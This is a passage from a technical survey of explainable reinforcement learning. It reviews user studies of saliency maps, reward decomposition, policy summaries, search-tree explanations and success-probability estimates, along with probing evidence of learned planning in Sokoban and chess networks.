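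Too much information was another problem. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. People in the control group could use a simple rule, such as "the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health", while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. Having both explanations also slowed people at every decision by more than the separate delays from maps and bars combined. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

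Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one. They also warn that their results may not hold for more complex games and that eight minutes per decision may not have been enough.

### HIGHLIGHTS: choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues picked their 14 decisions by hand to include both varied and similar situations. Any test of local explanations requires choosing which decisions to show, and people who see only uneventful moments may learn little, however good the explanations are.

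Dan Amir and Ofra Amir had published a method for making this choice, called HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It runs the agent many times and scores each state by how much is at stake:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

It then shows short clips around the states with the highest scores. For the delivery robot, the score is 11 when the battery is low and the corridor is blocked, 5 when the battery is low and the corridor is clear, and 1 whenever the battery is high. A two-clip summary would show the blocked corridor twice, once with the light on and once with it off. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a later version, avoids this repetition by leaving out states that closely resemble those already chosen.

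A summary of this kind is a global explanation. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined such summaries with saliency maps to see what each adds. The study trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One received the game's ordinary rewards, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

The team had to change the scoring formula for these agents. The game has nine joystick actions, several of which do the same thing, and the agents largely ignored some of them. The lowest Q-value could therefore be almost any number, so the team instead used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

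The 133 participants, recruited online, watched five clips of each agent. Some saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others saw random clips of the agent's play. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, shown as green shading on the video. Participants then selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. In a second task, they compared two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they chose the agent that scored more points.

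| Task | Random clips | Random clips and maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting important objects (average score) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the better agent (share correct) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the second row, so people who saw random clips without maps learned almost nothing about which agent was better. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made a significant difference in both tasks, except for choosing the better agent when both groups had maps.

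The saliency maps made no significant difference in any comparison. They came closest to doing so when people who saw random clips chose between agents (p = .062) and when people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described strategies (p = .088). The better descriptions came mostly from people who noticed that the agent responded to the area around Pac-Man.

Most people hardly used the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the first task mentioned the green shading, and even fewer did in the second. Some found the shading hard to follow in a moving picture. In pilot studies, others thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, because it seemed to consider more information, but such an agent hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps also differed too little between actions, as Huber's tests with randomised weights had shown.

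The scores for important objects depend partly on an assumption. Nobody knows for certain which objects a network relies on, so two of the researchers decided the right answers in advance, based on each agent's rewards. They also counted Pac-Man's own position as important for all three agents. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not attend to its goals as a person would. An agent rewarded for eating power pills could spend most of its time responding to the corridor in front of it.

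### Reward bars and an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues then replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They again compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly chosen moments, each with and without the bars. After screening, they had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

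The agents differed in their priorities. For example, a driving agent called "Fast and Furious" earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

In both games, both groups with reward bars did significantly better than both groups without them (p between .014 and .018 in the driving game, and below .001 for all four comparisons in Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS alone was better than random moments only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002), and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall in either game.

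Bars unsurprisingly work well for this task, since the questions are about reward types and each bar is labelled with one. People can nearly read off the answer. With a saliency map, they would have to guess why the agent responds to an object. A ghost may be highlighted because the agent is trying to eat it or to get away from it.

Septon, Huber and colleagues admit that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. There are further reasons to be careful about the size of the effect:

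- They decided what the Ms. Pac-Man agents preferred partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, and the bars show parts of those same Q-values.
- People with bars saw still images, while people without bars watched videos, so the format may also have influenced the results.
- The agents learned by HRA, so the bars show the numbers that determined their choices but may be poor forecasts of the rewards they will receive.

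A tall bar also doesn't always mean a high priority. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants saw bars only for the agent's chosen action. If we did the same for the delivery robot with a low battery and a clear corridor, the bars for Recharge would be 10 for delivery, 0 for stranding and −1 for charging. We would wrongly conclude that stranding didn't affect the robot's choice, because only the bars for Deliver show the risk.

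The summaries seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close together. Examples were whether the "Fast and Furious" agent preferred speeding up to changing lanes, and whether an agent trained to hunt blue ghosts preferred them to normal pills. The second agent's Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills were similar.

| Share of correct answers | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS | Random moments and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
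|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up or changing lanes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Blue ghosts or normal pills | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

This is weak evidence, because the margins of error overlap and the overall comparison found no benefit. Even the best group did no better on the blue ghosts than guessing, which would give 0.33 with three possible answers.

Still, choosing the right moments would plausibly help. If the delivery robot nearly always has a high battery and a clear corridor, bars from randomly chosen moments would show only deliveries and charging costs. HIGHLIGHTS would pick the rare states with a low battery, where the bars show the risk of stranding.

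In a separate pair of studies, Septon, Amitai and Amir (*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, 2023) combined reward bars with a method called contrastive highlights. The method simulates what happens after the agent's chosen action and after its second-best action, then shows both simulations side by side. It selects the moments where the simulations end in states whose values differ most.

The bars show what the agent expects to gain or lose, and the simulations show how those gains and losses come about. The first study had 90 participants, who each saw one kind of explanation (bars, simulations or both). The second had 50, who each saw all three kinds with different agents. In both studies, people judged an agent's priorities significantly better with bars and simulations together than with either alone.

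As with TalkToAgent, though, a single simulation can miss an unlikely outcome. If the robot with a low battery and a clear corridor happens to deliver its parcel in the simulation, it ends in a state worth 10, the same value as the fully charged state after Recharge. The program would then detect no difference between the two actions.

### Tests of what people can do with an explanation

The tasks in these experiments differed, and an explanation that helps people with one task may not help with another. Reward bars helped people describe an agent and rank its priorities, but didn't reliably help them predict its next move.

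Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should first decide who an explanation is for and what it should help them do, then measure whether they can do it. For people looking for faults in an agent, they discuss several tests. Each could be a question about the delivery robot:

| Test | Question about the robot | A weakness of the test |
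|---|---|---|
| Next action | The battery is high and the corridor is blocked. What will it do? | People may guess easily, and one action says little about a long plan |
| Goal | Did its training reward deliveries, or only avoiding getting stranded? | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to achieve in the next few steps? | There is no agreed definition of an agent's sub-goal |
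| Change of action | What would have to change for it to deliver? | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computing |

They also recommend measuring how long people take, although this varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

If an explanation names the agent's next action, we can't fairly test it by asking people to predict that action. Elashkin and Grumberg's explanations would likewise give away the answer to the last test, since they consist of the smallest changes that would make the agent act differently. Researchers have to test such explanations another way, for example in a new state.

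For people who work with an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team completes its task and how often its members get in each other's way. A team can work well without explanations, so these studies need a comparison group that gets none. For example, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gave 14 people text explanations, 10 audio explanations and 14 none. Most of them played video games at least weekly. The groups were so small that the researchers expected to detect only large effects.

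Gyevnar and Towers define a good explanation's "actionability" as its ability to affect or change what people do. Actionability alone isn't enough, because a bad argument can also change what people do. The tests in the table are stricter because their answers can be right or wrong.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) instead proposes measures that can be computed without users. Its method learns logical rules that describe an agent's policy and measures, for example, how different two sets of rules are. These measures are useful for comparing agents, but we still need user studies to find out whether people understand the rules.

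### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 people recruited online, using Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each question showed one moment of the game with an explanation, and people chose the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

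| Explanation | Correct goals | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards in the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video worked reasonably well. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent predicted negative rewards. For the other three goals, people who saw the forecast performed close to chance.

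SARFA's result isn't clearly below chance, but for every goal, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the picture people consider relevant to a goal differ from the parts that matter to networks. Puri and colleagues' favourable results with chess players concerned only single moves. A saliency map of one moment may contain very little information about the agent's long-term goal.

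The experiment has several weaknesses. There were only four questions per method, some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks later in the survey. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals badly, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

### Feeling sure and being right

People judged their own understanding poorly. They rated the sentence naming the next action almost as highly as the video, although they identified far fewer goals with the sentence. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their accuracy with it was second highest.

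People's confidence was just as unreliable. With the video, those who felt "very confident" were right 60.3% of the time, and those who felt "unconfident" 31.2%. With the sentence naming the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time. Septon, Huber and colleagues had similarly found that reward bars improved people's answers without making them noticeably more confident or satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS videos did.

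Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect such ratings because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. Comparing the ratings with objective results can also reveal explanations that make people confidently wrong.

Recent studies vary in how far they follow this advice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, tested whether they could find the cause of an agent's failure, and asked about their satisfaction and trust. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), summaries of how a team of agents behaved helped people answer questions about its coordination, though only 20 people took part. *ReShap* (2026) has people work out an agent's action by hand from a simplified version of its policy.

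Trust is the hardest of these things to judge from ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) measured it partly by asking people whether they were confident that the agents would act in line with the explanations, and the average rating was 4.38. ReShap also asks people to rate their trust, after they watch clips of two agents. We can't tell from such ratings whether the trust is deserved unless we compare them with how the agents behave.

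Huber and colleagues made that comparison by paying people to choose the better agent. If an explanation made people trust good and bad agents equally, their ratings would rise but they would still choose the wrong agent half the time.

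## 2020: the objection that these explanations are snapshots

In many of these user studies, participants saw explanations of single moments, then answered questions about the agent's goals or its next moves. The explanations often helped little, and Baier and Kaisers had suggested a possible reason in 2020. They argued that such explanations leave out what could happen after the action, which is what people would most want to know.

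### The argument for explaining searches

Baier and Kaisers proposed a new research field, explainable search. Their paper contains no experiments, and they argue from two imagined examples. In one, a chess tutor explains a recommended move by highlighting the upper left corner of the board as the most relevant part of the input. In the other, a rescue robot in a partly collapsed building tells its supervisor that moving left gives an 11% higher probability of clearing the first floor within ten minutes than moving right.

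Even if both explanations are accurate, the chess student would still want to know how the move puts pressure on the opponent's rook, and the supervisor how the robot plans to reach the first floor. Baier and Kaisers expect people to ask what exactly could happen next, which outcomes the agent explored and how it compared them.

They group the four techniques with human-style rationales because none of these refers explicitly to the different futures and later decisions an action could lead to. They grant that the techniques give interesting insights "in summary form", but call explanations of isolated decisions snapshots of a policy, because each covers one moment of behaviour that extends over time.

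They say this is because an agent that doesn't search can act without reasoning about its future. In support, they quote Sequeira and colleagues' remark that the "why" gets lost during learning.

This objection combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the explanations omit possible futures, the agents hold no such futures for an explanation to report, and people need to know about those futures.

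### Rationales borrowed from people

The human-style rationales come from *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2018), which treats explanation as translating an agent's decisions into the words people use to describe their own.

Suppose people steer the delivery robot by hand and comment on what they are doing. When the battery is low, someone might say, "I'd better charge now so I don't get stuck halfway." A translation system trained on such comments could produce this sentence whenever the robot recharges with a low battery. The sentence mentions a possible future and is easier to understand than a Q-value.

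But that future comes from the person who made the comment, so an explanation can refer to the future without being faithful. A second robot might have earned a reward in training for charging and lost nothing by getting stranded. It would recharge in the same state, and the system would produce the same sentence, although the risk of getting stranded had nothing to do with its choice.

### Different futures with the same explanation

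We can test whether the other explanations omit futures by changing what happens to the delivery robot without changing its Q-values. Suppose that a delivered parcel now brings either +20 or 0, with equal probability, instead of a certain +10. In the original world, recharging first guarantees the +10. In the new one, it leads to an even chance of +20 and 0. The expected reward for a delivery is the same:

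½ · 20 + ½ · 0 = 10

Every component Q-value therefore stays the same for both actions in all eight working states. The reward difference explanation, the relevant variables and the Shapley values also stay the same, because they depend only on values and actions that are the same in both worlds. If the robot used the same network in both, its saliency maps would be identical too. A reader therefore can't tell from any of these explanations which world the robot is in.

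The explanations are still faithful. The robot maximises its expected reward, so the difference between a certain 10 and the gamble plays no part in its choice. But the owner of the parcels may care a great deal about that difference, so an explanation can account fully for the agent's preference and still omit something a person needs to know before accepting the decision.

The objection applies less well to the minimal sufficient explanation (MSE). Khan and colleagues group states by their reward, so deliveries worth +20 form their own scenario, with 0.5 expected visits after Recharge. Deliveries worth 0 join the other states with no outcome reward, which together have 2.5 expected visits. The two terms add 20 and 50, raising the guaranteed value from −63 to 7, as in the original world. The explanation still has two sentences, but a reader now learns that recharging leads to a +20 delivery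 only about half the time.

However, expected numbers of visits don't record the order of events. Suppose a robot on a longer run visits a charging point and a steep ramp once each. It would be useful to know whether it charges before or after the climb, but without discounting, each place has an occupancy frequency of 1 in either case. Discounting gives earlier visits more weight, but different futures can still produce the same number. With a discount factor of 0.5, a visit that is certain to happen two steps from now has a frequency of 0.25, and so does a visit with a 50% chance of happening one step from now.

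The frequencies also don't show which events happen together. If a robot carries two parcels and each has a 50% chance of arriving, it may always deliver both or neither, or it may always deliver exactly one. The expected number of deliveries is 1 in both cases.

Baier and Kaisers accept that Khan and colleagues' method identifies good and bad states that an action could lead to, but they object that it doesn't detail how the action would lead to them. They could criticize a saliency map much more strongly, because it contains no outcomes.

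The missing detail isn't due to the lack of a search either. Khan and colleagues' program already has to follow the policy through a model of the world to calculate the frequencies, so it could also list the paths, but the explanation would become very long. Dodson and colleagues' advising program even refers to a later decision, because it compares what a student could do next term after each possible choice. When they discuss how hard search trees are to read, Baier and Kaisers quote Dodson and colleagues' paper, but they don't include its method in the group they criticise.

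### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The claim that a non-searching agent represents no futures for an explanation to report holds for the delivery robot, which stores only two Q-values for each state, but not for every network that selects actions without an external search. The best evidence against it comes from the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied.

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning helps. For every square, the researchers asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could check the answers only after the agent had finished playing.

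They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the answers from the network's activations. Each probe had just 160 adjustable numbers and used only the activations for the square in question. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Their predictions, when drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though these often had flaws.

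Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The predicted routes matched the agent's later behaviour more closely with more rounds. In some levels, the agent appeared to form a direct route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route in both. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.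 For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from untrained probes.

| Route changed | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Untrained | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Untrained | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans affect what this agent does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network also trained without a built-in model. They found that some groups of activations store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The connections between these groups encode how each action changes a position, so the network had learned part of a model of its world.

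Evidence from other tasks is less direct. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that simple decoders could recover a foraging agent's position up to 50–100 steps into the past and future from its network's memory. But a future position may be predictable just because the agent has habits, so decoding alone doesn't show that the agent chooses its actions by considering where they lead. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

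### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied only the engine's policy network, which proposes a move after processing the position once. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't, because these were likely to require looking ahead.

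They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first. To test this, they made a small change to each board, such as adding a piece. The change greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered board.

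At the tenth of the network's 15 layers, doing this for the square where the third move would end reduced the network's preference for the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Other squares mattered much less, except for the altered square and the one where the first move would end.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often passed information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, switching it off had an effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes of a network with random weights.

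These experiments followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues chose unusually complex positions, so the network may rely on simpler rules in ordinary ones.

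The network's training is another reason to be cautious about extending this result to other agents. The network doesn't search when it picks a move, but it learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version of Leela had carried out. The Sokoban agent had no such examples to learn from.

### A plan the network does not follow

Even if a network contains a plan, the plan may not be the reason for its action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated, for each layer of the same chess network, which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move appeared at a middle layer, but the network finally chose a different one.

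They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar selection rules. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, the network still represented the future moves of the correct line, and these representations still influenced its output. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its value estimate favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

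Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they altered the activations to counter this preference, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

A chess tutor that explained the network's moves by reading out its internal plan would therefore sometimes describe a winning sacrifice that the network does not play. To use an internal plan as an explanation, we need to show that it affected this choice and find out what else did.

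So Sequeira and colleagues' remark is too strong as a general claim about agents that don't search, but it fairly describes what such agents make readily available. Researchers needed specially designed probes and interventions to find these plans, and both games are played on a board where each square has its own place in the network. Nobody can expect to recover a plan as easily from a robot that has learned only two numbers for each state.

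### What a search tree contains

Baier and Kaisers mainly have Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in mind. It runs many simulations from the current state, often thousands. Each follows a path down a growing tree, mostly through actions that have done well so far but sometimes through less-tried ones. When a simulation reaches a new state, the program estimates that state's value by simulating further play or with a neural network. It then updates the average value and visit count of every state on the path. When time runs out, a chess engine such as Leela plays the move with the most visits.

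If the delivery robot searched like this with a low battery and a clear corridor, about 20 of 100 simulations that began with Deliver would end with the robot stranded, while none that began with Recharge would. The tree would also show that the robot plans to deliver after recharging. In the world with uncertain rewards, the tree would have separate branches for +20 and 0. It would therefore contain everything the component Q-values left out.

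A real tree is far too large to show to anyone. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, describe a program for the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough that cuts the tree down to its most relevant moves and summarises what lies below each of them. A user can ask several kinds of question:

| Question | Response |
|---|---|
| Why this move? | The program shows the likeliest next moves, some alternatives and how the move changes both players' chances |
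| Why not that move? | It compares what is likely to follow each of the two moves |
| What would you do in this future position? | The user steps through the tree and asks the same questions there |
| Would more thought about that move change your advice? | It runs extra simulations of the move and compares the results |
| What if the opponent replies like this? | It repeats the search with that reply fixed |
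| What if I help? | It interrupts a new search at important positions to ask the user for a move |

The last three questions can change the recommendation as well as explain it. Baier and Kaisers want this because neither the user nor the search is always right. A grandmaster may notice something the program has neglected, and a rescue supervisor may have information the robot lacks.

The program summarises part of a tree by reporting how many of its simulations reached good or bad scenarios that a designer has defined, such as the loss of a piece. For this idea, Baier and Kaisers cite Khan and colleagues' 2008 paper, one of the papers they criticise. Their own explanations therefore also contain summary frequencies, but the tree lets a user who isn't satisfied with a frequency look at the branches behind it.

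### Explaining a tree in words

Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, argue that the basic search tree contains relatively little information, most of it hard to turn into readable text. Their explanations use the extra statistics that improved versions of MCTS collect. Their program works in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no game-specific knowledge.

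One of these improvements tracks the best and worst results still possible from each position. In a game of Breakthrough, this let the program report that a move led to a proven win in two turns.

An example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five pieces in a row, is less helpful. The chosen move had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, but the program reported that 95 other moves had higher estimates, one of them 45.09 points higher. Its explanation was that the result had been influenced by a different score, based on simulations in which a move was played immediately or at any later point. This may describe the algorithm correctly, but a player learns hardly anything about the position from it.

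In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues use a language model to interpret a user's question, find the relevant part of a recorded search tree and write the answer. They point out that earlier systems such as LogiEx needed experts to adapt formal rules to each new problem. If the tree contains too little information about an action, their system can run more simulations from that point.

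They tested it with 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. In 15 cases, the language model identified the action the user was asking about. A manual check found all the main pieces of evidence in 15 of the 21 answers, but didn't measure whether the answers helped anyone.

One sample answer contradicts itself about the risk of moving down, giving it as 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another. The agent had moved left, at a stated risk of 58.4%. If 34.1% is correct, moving down was much safer, and the explanation's claim that the agent chose the less risky move is false. So a complete record of the search doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of it.

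### What a search tree costs

To build a search tree, an agent needs a model that predicts what each action will do. In chess, the rules provide this model, but a robot in a collapsed building would have to learn or approximate one. If the model is wrong, the simulated futures may be wrong too. Chance also affects the search. Baier and Kaisers note that two runs on the same problem can produce different trees and even different decisions.

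A good search also spends little time on bad actions, so it may collect hardly any evidence about the action a user asks about. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the tutor's move is so timid when the student could capture the queen. If the capture leads to an obviously bad exchange, the search may not have explored it at all.

After the question, the program can run more simulations to show the student why capturing the queen is a bad idea, but these simulations played no part in the original choice. To explain why the search ignored the capture, we would have to explain the learned knowledge that guided the search.

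The same problem occurs whenever a neural network evaluates the states at the end of the tree. Suppose the delivery robot's search stopped right after Recharge and a network gave the charged robot a value of 10. The tree would contain that value, but nothing about the delivery that makes the charged battery valuable. To explain the value, we would need the techniques that Baier and Kaisers criticise, or similar ones.

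They acknowledge this problem and compare the network to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow, deliberate thinking. A good explanation of such a program should cover both. Baier and colleagues likewise conclude that each explanation method they discuss in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics could in principle be used outside its own area.

### Do people need to see the futures?

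Baier and Kaisers support their claim about what people need with the chess and rescue examples, and leave user studies of their MCTS explanations to future work. In *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people to rate explanations of an MCTS program's moves. SameGame is a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks and scores more points for larger groups. Most participants were experts in AI but new to the game.

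Each explanation used statistics from the search (such as the best score found), features of the board (such as the size of its groups), or both. It covered only the recommended move, compared that move with alternatives, or described a sequence of future moves. Participants rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Explanation covers | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
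| The recommended move only | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Alternative moves | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| A sequence of future moves | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

People found explanations with future moves more useful than explanations of the recommended move alone. But they found comparisons with alternatives about as useful as future sequences, or slightly more so. The type of information mattered more than whether an explanation included future moves or alternatives, since explanations based on board features scored much better than those based on search statistics. Each of the nine explanation types used a different board position, so some of these differences may come from the positions.

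The study also included a deliberately misleading explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for another one. Its average usefulness rating was 3.45, almost the same as for the genuine explanation combining both kinds of information about future moves. Sironi and colleagues suggest that its length made it seem complete and distracted people from checking its reasons. These ratings therefore can't show whether seeing future moves helped anyone understand the program.

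The earlier experiments with non-searching agents are better evidence because they tested people's answers. People judged an agent's priorities best when they saw simulations alongside the reward bars, and judged its goal best when they watched a video of its play. Seeing what happens after an action seems to help people answer such questions, but none of these experiments needed a search tree to show them what happens.

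## Describing expected futures without a search tree

A program can describe what an agent's actions lead to even if the agent doesn't search. It can run the agent forward in a simulation after the decision, or it can learn forecasts from experience. Researchers have tried both since 2018.

### Simulating the alternative a user has in mind

People often want to compare an agent's behaviour with a whole alternative course of action, not just one different move. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The paper's program simulates both routes, using a model of how actions change the state. If no model exists, a separate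 program has to learn one.

To simulate the user's alternative, the program first turns it into a policy by adding a bonus Q_I to the agent's learned Q-values Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Only the actions the user asked about get a bonus, which should be just large enough for the agent to prefer them. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its normal behaviour.

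(The published formula doesn't always achieve this. It multiplies the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards by 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. For the delivery robot with a low battery and a clear corridor, the difference is 0 − (−1) = 1, but Deliver needs a bonus of more than 5, so ε would have to exceed 4.)

Users may not understand states and rewards, so the program translates them into descriptions of situations and outcomes. Classifiers recognise situations such as "next to a trap", and a designer marks each possible outcome as good or bad. The program then uses a sentence template to list the situations and outcomes that the agent will meet over the next few actions. To compare two policies, the program can list only the consequences that the alternative policy lacks.

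In the version van der Waa and colleagues work out, the simulation follows only the most probable transition at each step, so it leaves out the delivery robot's risk of stranding. The cost of charging is then the only outcome unique to the robot's own choice, and the explanation would give a disadvantage of recharging but none of its advantages. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest keeping all possible transitions with their probabilities, which would include the risk.

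In a survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid problem and chose the ones that helped them more. They preferred explanations of the agent's policy to explanations of a single action, and ample information to less. The survey measured only preferences, and Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

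*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classifies this method as model-agnostic, meaning it can explain any kind of agent. But it needs a model of the agent's environment, and any error in that model carries over into the explanation. TalkToAgent, the more recent system by Kim and colleagues, also simulates alternatives. It distinguishes between questions about a different action, behaviour or policy.

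### Recording the chance of success

Another approach is to give users one number that they already understand. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, wanted robots to justify an action by its probability of success. They compared three ways to get this number:

- **From memory.** The program stores every action taken in every state during training. It divides the number of times an action was part of a successful run by the number of times the robot took it. The team had introduced this method in 2019.
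- **By learning it.** The program keeps a second table next to the Q-values and updates it after every step.
- **From the Q-value.** A formula converts the Q-value directly, so the program stores nothing extra.

The second table follows the rule

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α · [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

where α sets the size of the correction, φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action it takes next. For the trained delivery robot, P would be 1 for Recharge and 0.8 for Deliver. The robot could then say that recharging first gives it a 100% chance of delivering the parcel, compared with 80% if it sets out now. This is easier to understand than Q-values of 9 and 4, and it includes the risk.

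The formula starts from the idea that a reward R_T that arrives after n steps has a Q-value of about R_T · γⁿ, so a lower Q-value means that the goal is further away. After some scaling, the estimate is

P = (1 − σ) · [½ · log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R_T) + 1]

where σ is the amount of randomness in the robot's movements. The program cuts off results below 0 or above 1. Cruz and colleagues chose the scaling so that the curve would resemble the results of the other two methods, and it has no basis in probability theory.

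The formula therefore does not distinguish delay from risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is certain to arrive in four steps has a Q-value of about 0.66, which the formula converts to a 91% chance of success. An action that earns the same reward immediately half the time, and otherwise nothing, has a Q-value of 0.5, which the formula converts to 85%. For the delivery robot, the Q-value of 4 for Deliver happens to give the correct chance, 80%. But if the penalty for stranding were 30 points instead of 20, the Q-value would be 2 and the formula would give 65%, even though the chance of delivery would not change.

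The main test used a simulated robot that had to get from one room to another by either of two symmetrical routes. The rooms along the way had exits that ended the run in failure. Cruz and colleagues trained 20 robots for 300 runs each and used the memory method as the benchmark. The formula's average squared error was between 0.0045 and 0.0095, and the learned table's was between 0.0110 and 0.0178. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points. As a control, they added random noise to the benchmark, which produced errors of 0.0166 to 0.0271. For one action, the learned table did slightly worse than this control.

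These results don't show that the formula is the most accurate, because the benchmark isn't the true probability. The memory method keeps counting failures from early training even after the robot has learned to avoid them. After 50 runs in one experiment, it gave success rates of 48% for going left and 70% for going right. The routes were equally good, but the robot had so far had more success on the right. After 300 runs, the rates were similar.

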